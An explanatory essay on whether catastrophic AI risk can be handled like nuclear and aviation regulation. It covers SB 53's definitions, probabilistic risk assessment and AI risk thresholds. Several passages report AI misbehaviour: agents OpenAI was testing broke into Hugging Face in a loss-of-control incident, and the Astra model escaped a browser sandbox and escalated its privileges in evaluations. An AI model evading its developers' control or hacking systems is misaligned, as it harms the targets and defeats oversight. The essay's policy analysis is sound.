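# Can catastrophic AI risks be managed as routine technical regulation?

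## What treating a catastrophic risk as technical means

Most countries leave the safety of nuclear reactors, airliners and chemical plants to expert agencies. A legislature passes a statute, the agency turns it into measurable requirements, and a company must show that it meets them in order to operate. Since 2025, several American states and the European Union have begun writing roughly similar rules for the most capable AI models, because they might help cause deaths or damage on the scale of an industrial disaster or well beyond it. People who take this danger seriously disagree about whether ordinary regulation can contain it.

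The operator of a nuclear plant knows the safety requirements in advance. An inspector compares readings and maintenance records with those requirements, and the operator can dispute the finding. A government can also stop a technology by order, in the extreme case by presidential decree. A partial example occurred in the United States on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing national security powers. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the letter demanded that the company cut off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers. It described the government's concern, a possible way around the safeguards on cybersecurity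 tasks, as narrow, and said it had received no detailed written support for it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls in this way (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California wrote the definition that other states have since copied. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to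 either of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things, described below. Three things do not count: information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

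The main clause of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's word for word, and the bill adds that a fall in share value is not a loss of property. Illinois legislators passed a third version in June 2026, with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical".

The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no number for how likely. "Foreseeable and material" could cover a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and a regulator who wanted to refuse a model on this basis would have to choose a threshold. The definition is also limited to a "single incident". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set the threshold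 at 100 people. The final text halved that number but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", so it would apparently exclude a model that helped to kill ten people in each of ten unconnected incidents. In what follows, "catastrophic risk" has a slightly wider meaning: the chance that a single event or chain of events kills or injures many people or does damage in the billions.

Researchers often use "catastrophic" to mean something far larger than the law does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the examples of several million deaths, which is tens of thousands of times the legal threshold, or severe disruption of the global order. It treats existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. This subset includes human extinction, and also a permanent loss of control over AI systems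 if people could never recover from it.

These distinctions affect whether ordinary regulation can work. Aviation agencies have long dealt with accidents that kill 50 people. After such an accident, there are investigators, survivors and other manufacturers who can change their designs. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. The number of people at risk also affects what probability of disaster is tolerable. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 50 people amounts to 0.00005 expected deaths a year, which most agencies would ignore. The same chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, not counting the generations that would never be born.

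Permanent loss of control is a different problem because it may not begin with any deaths. An agency's strongest tool is withdrawing permission, which works only while people can still switch the system off. Regulation might therefore work well against catastrophes as the law defines them but do little to prevent a permanent loss of control.

### The routes to catastrophe that regulators name

In the first of SB 53's three routes, a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A person carries out the attack, and the model makes up for skills that person lacks. Chin breaks the route into a hazard (a model with the relevant knowledge), an event (somebody releases the agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). The hazard is hard to remove because the knowledge that would help an attacker make a pathogen also helps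 a medical researcher study one. The exclusion for public information matters most on this route. Under it, a model that merely repeats a textbook poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, even if the information is dangerous.

The second clause, on cyberattacks, is narrow. The model must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. If a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, the attack seems to fall outside this clause, though the damage could be the same.

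The third route is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which means it does something the people responsible for it did not want and gets around their attempts to prevent or stop it. The second and third routes can overlap. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes the episode as a loss-of-control incident that led to a hack. Whether such an episode reaches California's threshold depends on the casualties and losses, not on how far the agents evaded control.

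According to Chin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar list: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Chin also distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. A gradual loss, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, fits badly with a statute framed around a single incident.

Engineering methods may suit some routes better than others. Chin classes the weapons route as linear, meaning that one step leads to the next, and recommends traditional risk management for linear risks. For harm that emerges from feedback and interaction within a complex system, Chin recommends techniques that study the system as a whole. This seems right but incomplete, because the weapons route involves an attacker who looks for the weakest point in the safety design, a problem that reactors mostly lack.

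### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Political scientists of the Copenhagen School use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional action rather than routine regulation. It requires someone to make the claim, something to protect, and an audience that accepts or rejects the claim. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that successful securitization shows only that the claim persuaded people, whether the danger is real or imaginary.

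Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that politics follows a different logic for risks than for threats. A threat is a direct cause of harm, he wrote, while a risk concerns the conditions that make harm possible. Securitization therefore leads to defence against an enemy, while "riskification", his word for treating an issue as a risk, leads to "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (quoted in Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*). He applied this to climate change, which has no enemy to deter. Corry was disagreeing with a number of writers who, around 2010, held that talk of risk was simply securitization spreading, with exceptional measures becoming permanent and reaching merely hypothetical dangers.

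Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who found both vocabularies in American government documents on AI, set them beside normal politics in a scheme that they adapted from earlier work by Rhinard and colleagues:

| Way of handling a danger | How people describe it | What action follows | What the description justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based securitization | An existential threat that will do direct harm to something valued | Defence against the threat | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action |
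| Risk-based governance (riskification) | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precaution, including safety margins |
| Normal politics | Something that people can measure and adjust | A search for the greatest benefit overall | Trade-offs with other goods |

Suppose a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. An official who treats this as a threat names a terrorist group or a rival state and asks for the power to act immediately. An official who treats it as a risk asks who can buy the materials and how often the model's safeguards fail, then seeks a safety requirement with some margin for error. In normal politics, people also ask how much the safeguards would slow medical research, and the parties bargain over that tradeoff.

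Routine technical regulation draws on the second and third of these, but it differs from riskification. Morsut and Engen illustrate riskification with the COVID-19 lockdowns, which they say the authorities explained openly and the public accepted as legitimate. Yet a lockdown is an extraordinary measure, because it confines millions of people who have infected nobody. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who apply this category to AI policy, count a government action as extraordinary if it is precautionary, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Measures can be extraordinary to different degrees. A safety margin is mildly precautionary and a ban on all AI research would be severely so, and calm talk of probabilities can support either.

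*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), by Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, introduced the concept of technification, which means framing an issue as one for experts alone. The paper is about computer security, where most of the public cannot check what specialists claim. Technification gives those specialists authority and presents their agenda as politically neutral, which it may not be.

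This is a fair warning about AI regulation. California's legislators made a political choice when they chose 50 people over 100 and left out a course of conduct. No measurement settled either question, yet the result now looks like a technical parameter. The warning does not show that experts should stay out of regulation, though. A legislature can debate the number in public, vote on it, and then ask an agency to find out whether a given model stays within it. Technification becomes a problem when the agency or the company also chooses the number.

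### A working definition

Routine technical regulation means that an expert body applies standing rules, deciding by measurement and published criteria rather than by case-by-case political choice or emergency power. It has five steps.

1. Set a limit. Someone with the authority to do so states how much harm, at what probability, is too much.
2. Estimate the risk. Analysts work out how a particular system could cause that harm and how likely this is.
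3. Gather evidence. The developer tests the system, and people who do not depend on the developer check the results.
4. Permit or refuse. The agency compares the evidence with the limit, and a refusal binds the company.
5. Learn from accidents. Investigators establish what went wrong, and the agency changes the rules for everyone.

The June letter to Anthropic rested on existing legal powers, but it gave the company no published limit against which to test Fable 5. The order skipped most of the list and went straight to refusal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally distrusts regulators, complains that the executive can punish an AI company without a specific statute or rules set in advance.

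A regulator can act quickly and still be routine if its powers and the grounds for using them are set beforehand, as when an aviation authority grounds an airliner within hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous if the developer refuses to act. The panel also wanted state safety standards and state-licensed auditors. If the standards define "dangerous", the shutdown power is step four carried out quickly, but if they do not, it is closer to the June letter.

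Whether a catastrophe happens reveals very little about how well the approach works, because such events are rare. If the limit is one catastrophe in a thousand years, an industry that meets it has about a 99% chance of getting through any given decade without one. An industry twenty times as dangerous still has about an 82% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that regulation was working.

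The fairer test is whether each step can work. The approach succeeds if a regulator can set a meaningful limit, if independent experts reach roughly the same estimate from the same evidence, if the answer arrives before the model is in wide use, and if a refusal holds even when the company or the government opposes it. It fails if any of these conditions is not met and more money, staff or research could not fix the problem in time. It would also fail, less visibly, if the dangerous models came from developers outside the agency's reach, or if the agency kept blocking harmless models and made nobody safer. The answer could well differ by route, since step three may be feasible for a model's knowledge of pathogens and much harder for its tendency to evade control.

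## How nuclear and aviation safety regulation works

Proposals for regulating AI often borrow from nuclear power and civil aviation. Regulators in both industries have set numerical targets for how rare disasters should be. A few years without a disaster are little evidence that a target has been met, so engineers estimate the risk, and they have disagreed for about fifty years over how much to trust the estimates.

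### From a list of accidents to a calculation

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated American reactors until 1975, listed particular accidents, such as a sudden loss of cooling water, and required designers to show that a plant would cope with each of them, even under pessimistic assumptions. Engineers call these "design basis accidents" and the approach "deterministic". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC, still regulated mainly in this way two decades later, according to NRC (1995). Because no such list is complete, the AEC also wanted "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, ending with a sealed containment building around the reactor.

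The AEC's approach left out how likely a worse accident was. Hossein Nourbakhsh's NRC history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, notes that the AEC never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" or quantified the remaining risk.

In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), describes how nuclear engineers came to need an estimate of the probability of a disaster. They had assumed that a reactor's containment building would hold in every case, so that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside. In 1966, experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a melted core might break through the containment building. Engineers then had to concede that a disaster was possible and argue that it was too improbable to matter.

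Early attempts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident went badly. One contractor concluded that an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric estimated a chance of less than one in 400 trillion that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

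In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do better. His team of about 60 people took three years to produce the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

The method combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree traces one of those failures back to pumps, valves and switches whose failure rates engineers know from experience. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of one particular accident. Adding the frequencies of all the branches that end with a damaged core gives the plant's core damage frequency.

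### A small event tree

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its connection to the grid. The reactor shuts down, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the plant still needs power to cool it. *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update* (2011) puts the frequency of such losses at 0.028 per reactor-year for running American reactors, or about one every 36 years at each reactor. The other probabilities below are round numbers for illustration.

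| Step | Probability of the step | Frequency so far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses its grid connection | (starting event) | 0.028 |
| Both backup diesel generators fail (1 in 20 each) | 0.0025 | 0.00007 |
| Nobody restores power before the fuel overheats | 0.1 | 0.000007 |
| Containment fails early and releases a large amount of radioactivity | 0.1 | 0.0000007 |

Core damage would happen by this route about once in 143,000 reactor-years, and a large early release about once in 1.4 million. A real PRA adds up the frequencies of many such sequences.

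The second row is the weak point because multiplying one in 20 by one in 20 assumes that the two diesels fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of diesel failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel. The chance of losing both then rises from 0.0025 to about 0.007, and the chance of core damage by this route rises to one in 51,000.

That change could reverse a regulator's conclusion. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of a risk limit. If the limit is one core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years, a single issue may contribute no more than about one in 100,000. This plant meets that standard only under the first assumption.

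A single event can disable both a safety system and its backup. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's grid connection and the resulting tsunami flooded most of its backup diesel generators. The frequency of initiating events, such as grid losses, can also change over time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) attributes 16% of grid losses at American nuclear plants between 1987 and 2008 to weather, but 33% of those between 2009 and 2023.

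### The trouble with WASH-1400's certainty

For years, regulators had assumed that the chance of a meltdown was roughly one in a million per reactor-year. Rasmussen's draft, published in 1974, put it at one in 17,000, almost 60 times as high. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure rather than from the large accidents on the AEC's list.

The final version of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) came with a far more reassuring summary for the public. The summary said that a person living near a reactor had a one-in-five-billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with one in 4,000 for a motor accident. It gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. The motor figure was based on recorded deaths, while the reactor figure was calculated for an accident that had never happened at an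 American commercial plant.

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method and called the study a substantial advance, but it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate, and the study team had been unable to quantify shared causes of failure. The NRC accepted the criticism. Its chairman told Congress that it had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

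The industry thought this went too far. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work by the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility research body, argues that the study's results were probably pessimistic and, if optimistic, were off by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, cites the institute's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, though not necessarily "greatly" so. Lewis's group had objected to the study's unwarranted precision and had never claimed that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen thought. NRC staff later accepted the point about precision, writing in a study of several plants that a core damage frequency cannot be calculated with absolute certainty and is best expressed as a probability distribution.

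In 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, a small leak and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to risk. PRA might have faded away without the accident, which NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* credits with bringing the method back.

### The safety goals and the accident record

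The accident also pushed the NRC to say how safe reactors should be. In 1986 it adopted two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

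Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed translates these into yearly chances of one in 2 million and one in 500,000. The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. Like California's figure of 50 people, the 0.1% figure was a judgement about what to accept.

The health goals are awkward to apply to each plant, so NRC staff use two simpler limits in their place. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

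These numbers have less legal force than AI proposals sometimes imply. The NRC has said that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation", and in 1990 the commissioners said that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A company gets its licence by complying with detailed engineering rules. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether those rules are good enough and whether a proposed change to a plant is acceptable. For example, if a plant exceeds the limit for large early releases, staff expect the owner's proposed changes not to increase that risk.

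This modest system took years to build, and it has gaps. The NRC also wanted to limit the frequency of a "large release" to one in a million reactor-years, but its staff could not find a workable definition of "large". Every definition they tried made the limit far stricter than the health goals, and they gave up in 1993. The NRC still has no goal for land contamination, although its staff pointed out that Chernobyl had shown how much damage contamination could do to a society.

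If the world's roughly 400 operating power reactors were all exactly at the core damage limit, there would be 0.04 core damage events a year, or one every 25 years. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, so at the limit one would expect two such events. The actual number is somewhat higher, though how much higher depends on which events one counts.

| What counts as an event | Number | Approximate rate |
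|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents at large commercial plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 reactor-years |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 reactor-years |
| The same five, plus smaller fuel melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 1 in 2,500 reactor-years |

None of these counts shows whether reactors meet the limit. If the true rate were one in 10,000, chance would produce three or more accidents about a third of the time. The reactors also differ greatly. Chernobyl's design had no close Western equivalent, and the American limit never applied in the Soviet Union or Japan. After seventy years of commercial nuclear power, we therefore know the accident rate only to within a factor of several.

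### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each dangerous failure on an aircraft. American and European rules require a "catastrophic failure condition", one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, to be "extremely improbable". Official guidance interprets this as about once in a billion flight hours.

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion flight hours from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and dividing that rate equally among them gives one per billion hours for each.

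No single component is reliable enough to meet aviation safety rules, so manufacturers rely on redundancy. If an aircraft carries three flight computers that each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The rules also prohibit any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

This is the same multiplication as in the event tree, and it has the same weakness. Extra engines offer little protection against a mistake repeated on every engine. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet during the same round of maintenance, and all three stopped in flight. The crew restarted one and landed.

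Checking the calculation by testing is impractical because showing that a failure is very rare takes a very large number of failure-free hours. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophic failure in any one hour. The chance of getting through *n* hours without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. After *n* hours with no failures, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

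To show that *p* is below one in a billion, testers would therefore need three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many hours. Flight tests of a new airliner last a few thousand hours. From 3,000 hours without a failure, testers can conclude only that *p* is probably below one in 1,000, a bound a million times weaker than the requirement.

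The same formula shows how little WASH-1400's risk estimate rested on operating experience. At the time, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record ruled out a rate above about one melt in 67 reactor-years. Rasmussen's draft gave one in 17,000, a figure that had to depend on calculation. AEC staff had also wanted to limit each type of major accident to one in 10 million reactor-years. Wellock remarks that verifying such a figure would take generations, and with today's 400 reactors the formula gives 75,000 years.

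The 3/*n* rule is optimistic in assuming that future hours will resemble the tested ones. A new engine, route or kind of pilot error weakens the inference by an amount that the formula does not measure.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners very rarely crash, even though tests cannot establish that they are as safe as the rules demand, and the calculations depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, starts from these limits in his book *Rational Accidents*.

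Downer argues that airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly them in enormous numbers. A new airliner inherits most of its features from predecessors with many millions of hours in service. Crash investigators found weaknesses in those predecessors that no analyst had predicted, and the manufacturers fixed them. On this account, regulators can trust a new aircraft mainly because it resembles old ones, and the reliability attributed to the one-in-a-billion calculation came from experience.

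Downer thinks reactors lack this basis. There are only a few hundred of them, and their designs vary. Severe accidents are too rare to reveal most of the hidden flaws, and too destructive for anyone to want more of them to learn from. Reactors might be as safe as their owners calculate, but in Downer's view nobody can know whether they are.

This seems right about the overall number but is less persuasive about the parts, because many of them fail often enough for ordinary statistics. The grid-loss frequency in the event tree, for instance, rests on 37 recorded events. Engineers cannot so easily observe how failures combine or what they have left out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, criticizes such omissions in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. It argues that plant risk assessments assume full compliance with safety requirements and no design problems,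 although plants report more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year.

Many engineers would accept much of this but reply that PRA is most useful for ranking a plant's weaknesses. In 1979, the NRC told its staff that they could use PRA to compare accident sequences, but not to estimate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) reported that every plant-specific assessment had exposed vulnerabilities more or less peculiar to that plant, which owners could generally fix with cheap changes to procedures or minor design modifications. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1998–2013* reports that a complete loss of alternating current accounts for over 70% of the overall risk at some American plants, so an owner of such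 a plant would know to spend money on generators and batteries first.

Some errors that make absolute risk estimates unusable don't affect the ranking of risks. If every probability is ten times too low, for example, the order stays the same. But the ranking omits any accident that nobody thought of, and an error that affects only some accident sequences can put them in the wrong order. The commissioners trusted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to identify the dominant risks and the negligible ones, but called the cases in between "more problematic".

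The engineers' reply therefore defends PRA well but numerical limits less well. Finding a plant's worst weakness is valuable even if nobody knows its exact probability. Deciding whether the plant meets a limit of one in 10,000 requires the absolute number, which Lewis and Downer doubt.

### What AI researchers borrow

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many concern arms races, deterrence or international agencies. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation, often drawing on aviation, medicines and finance as well. These researchers want developers to set risk thresholds in advance, and some would require developers to show that they stay below them. Several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit companies or respond to incidents, and some study the NRC and the American aviation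 regulator as possible models. Others adapt nuclear liability law or the reporting of accidents and near misses to AI.

Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks if it adapts them. She also records the standard objections, including that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies dominate it and that experts disagree about the danger. She replies that the points where a comparison fails can be useful, because they show which methods will not transfer. That is a reasonable defence of studying reactors, but it does not establish how much of their regulation would work for AI.

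Much of nuclear and aviation safety regulation depends on a stable design. A reactor runs for decades with largely the same equipment, so engineers can collect failure rates for its pumps and valves and use those rates for the next plant. AI developers replace their leading models within months. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, so a failure rate measured on one version may be of little use in predicting the next version's.

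Reactor analysts could also rely on known physics. Rasmussen's team knew roughly at what temperature the fuel would melt and that decay heat would continue after shutdown, so they could work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. No comparable theory connects the billions of numbers inside an AI model to what it will do in a new situation. An analyst drawing an event tree for such a model may be unsure which branches to include as well as how likely each one is. Makrehchi (2025) similarly argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that opacity leaves "unknown unknowns" in how models reach decisions.

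A reactor's location is fixed too. The NRC could define its health goals for people living within one mile and 10 miles because radioactivity comes from a known place and most of the exposure would be nearby. An AI model can run in many countries at once, and its users can cause harm far from where it runs. Makrehchi adds that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a model spreads cheaply once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A regulator has no obvious group of neighbours whose risk from the model it could compare with their other risks, and no checkpoint where an inspector could stop a copy.

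It is less clear that AI lacks a service record, because a popular model can accumulate use far faster than any aircraft. A billion conversations would reveal a great deal about common errors. But by the 3/*n* rule, a billion conversations without a catastrophe would show only that the rate is probably below three per billion, which is compatible with three catastrophes in the next billion. Even that bound assumes that people will keep using the model in the same ways, which is no longer true once an attacker finds a new way around its safeguards.

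## Who sets the acceptable level of AI risk, and how

Someone has to choose a limit before a regulator can check an AI model against it. The NRC's commissioners chose one for American reactors in 1986. AI companies mostly choose their own, and their limits describe what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is. Economists can derive a limit from costs and lives saved, but critics reply that no calculation can settle who should bear a danger and for whose benefit.

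### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a maximum probability for a harm of a given severity, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen, and any model that has it must have extra safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains the difference and argues that AI developers need both.

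A model's risk can change while its ability stays the same, because risk also depends on other factors. Suppose that 20 people a year want to make a particular pathogen, that 5% of them get past a model's safeguards, and that 2% of those succeed with its help. That gives 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If the developer publishes the model's weights and all 20 can remove the safeguards, the figure rises to 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. A test of ability alone would not distinguish the two cases. These numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to find, which is the main reason to prefer capability thresholds.

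Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that these risks are hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates depend on modelling and expert opinion. A company knows what its model can do and how customers use it, while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A risk threshold also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk, which is easy to do when the calculation is uncertain. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

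A capability threshold avoids some of these problems, but somebody still has to decide where to set it. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company, or preferably a regulator, first state how much risk is too much. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check models against it. Because the risk estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform the threshold but not to determine it.

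Most companies seem to skip the first step, which is deciding how much risk is acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", but the pledge let them base these on either risk or capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds had become the most common approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to keep risk at an "acceptable" level and to avoid "severe harm" without defining either term. The reviewers acknowledged that the science was immature, but pointed out that the company would operate with some risk tolerance whether or not it stated one.

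A company that releases a model has accepted some chance of disaster, even if it doesn't say how large. Leaving out the number only makes it harder for outsiders to challenge the decision.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also point out that when a threshold is not tied to a particular route to harm, it is hard to work out how strong the safeguards need to be. They worry, too, that many developers consider only how much risk a model adds to what already exists. That baseline might be the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one.

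Suppose every company approves a model if it raises the risk by no more than 10% over the riskiest model already on the market. After ten increases of 10%, the risk is 2.6 times its original level, even though every company followed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A European transport rule also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to add no risk at all, which prevents this gradual rise. Koessler and colleagues would at least state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

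### The EU's acceptance criteria

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives detailed instructions for setting such limits. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones on the European market. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

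For the main systemic risks, a company that signs the Code must define measurable "risk tiers" in terms of the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. The definitions may also include an estimate of risk. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and forecasts when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

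Before releasing a model, the company estimates the probability and severity of each harm. This estimate doesn't have to be a number either. It can be a word such as "moderate", or a table that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. The company then applies its criteria with a safety margin, to allow for tests that underestimate the model, improvements after the test and safeguards that people circumvent. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add protections and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

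The Code therefore prescribes the form of the limit, but the company decides which ability belongs in which tier, how large the margin is and what "acceptable" means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the Code the same way. Providers choose the level of risk themselves, but they must do so in advance, which keeps them from relaxing the standard just before a launch. This matters because a company that has spent a year and a great deal of money on a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

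The protection is only partial, because a company may revise its framework as long as it records how and why. The EU's AI Office receives each version in full within five business days, so it would at least notice if a tier became looser. Whether the Office could reject a limit as too lax depends on the Code's legal force. The Code contains no figure for comparison, so two signatories could accept very different levels of the same risk. Each must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but the Code does not require it to give them any influence.

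### What happened when models reached a threshold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a company applies its own limit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the same condition applies during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

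- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cited this and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the final decision, which named Astra as the first model at the Critical level. In expert-led assessments, Astra had escaped a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access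 into full control.

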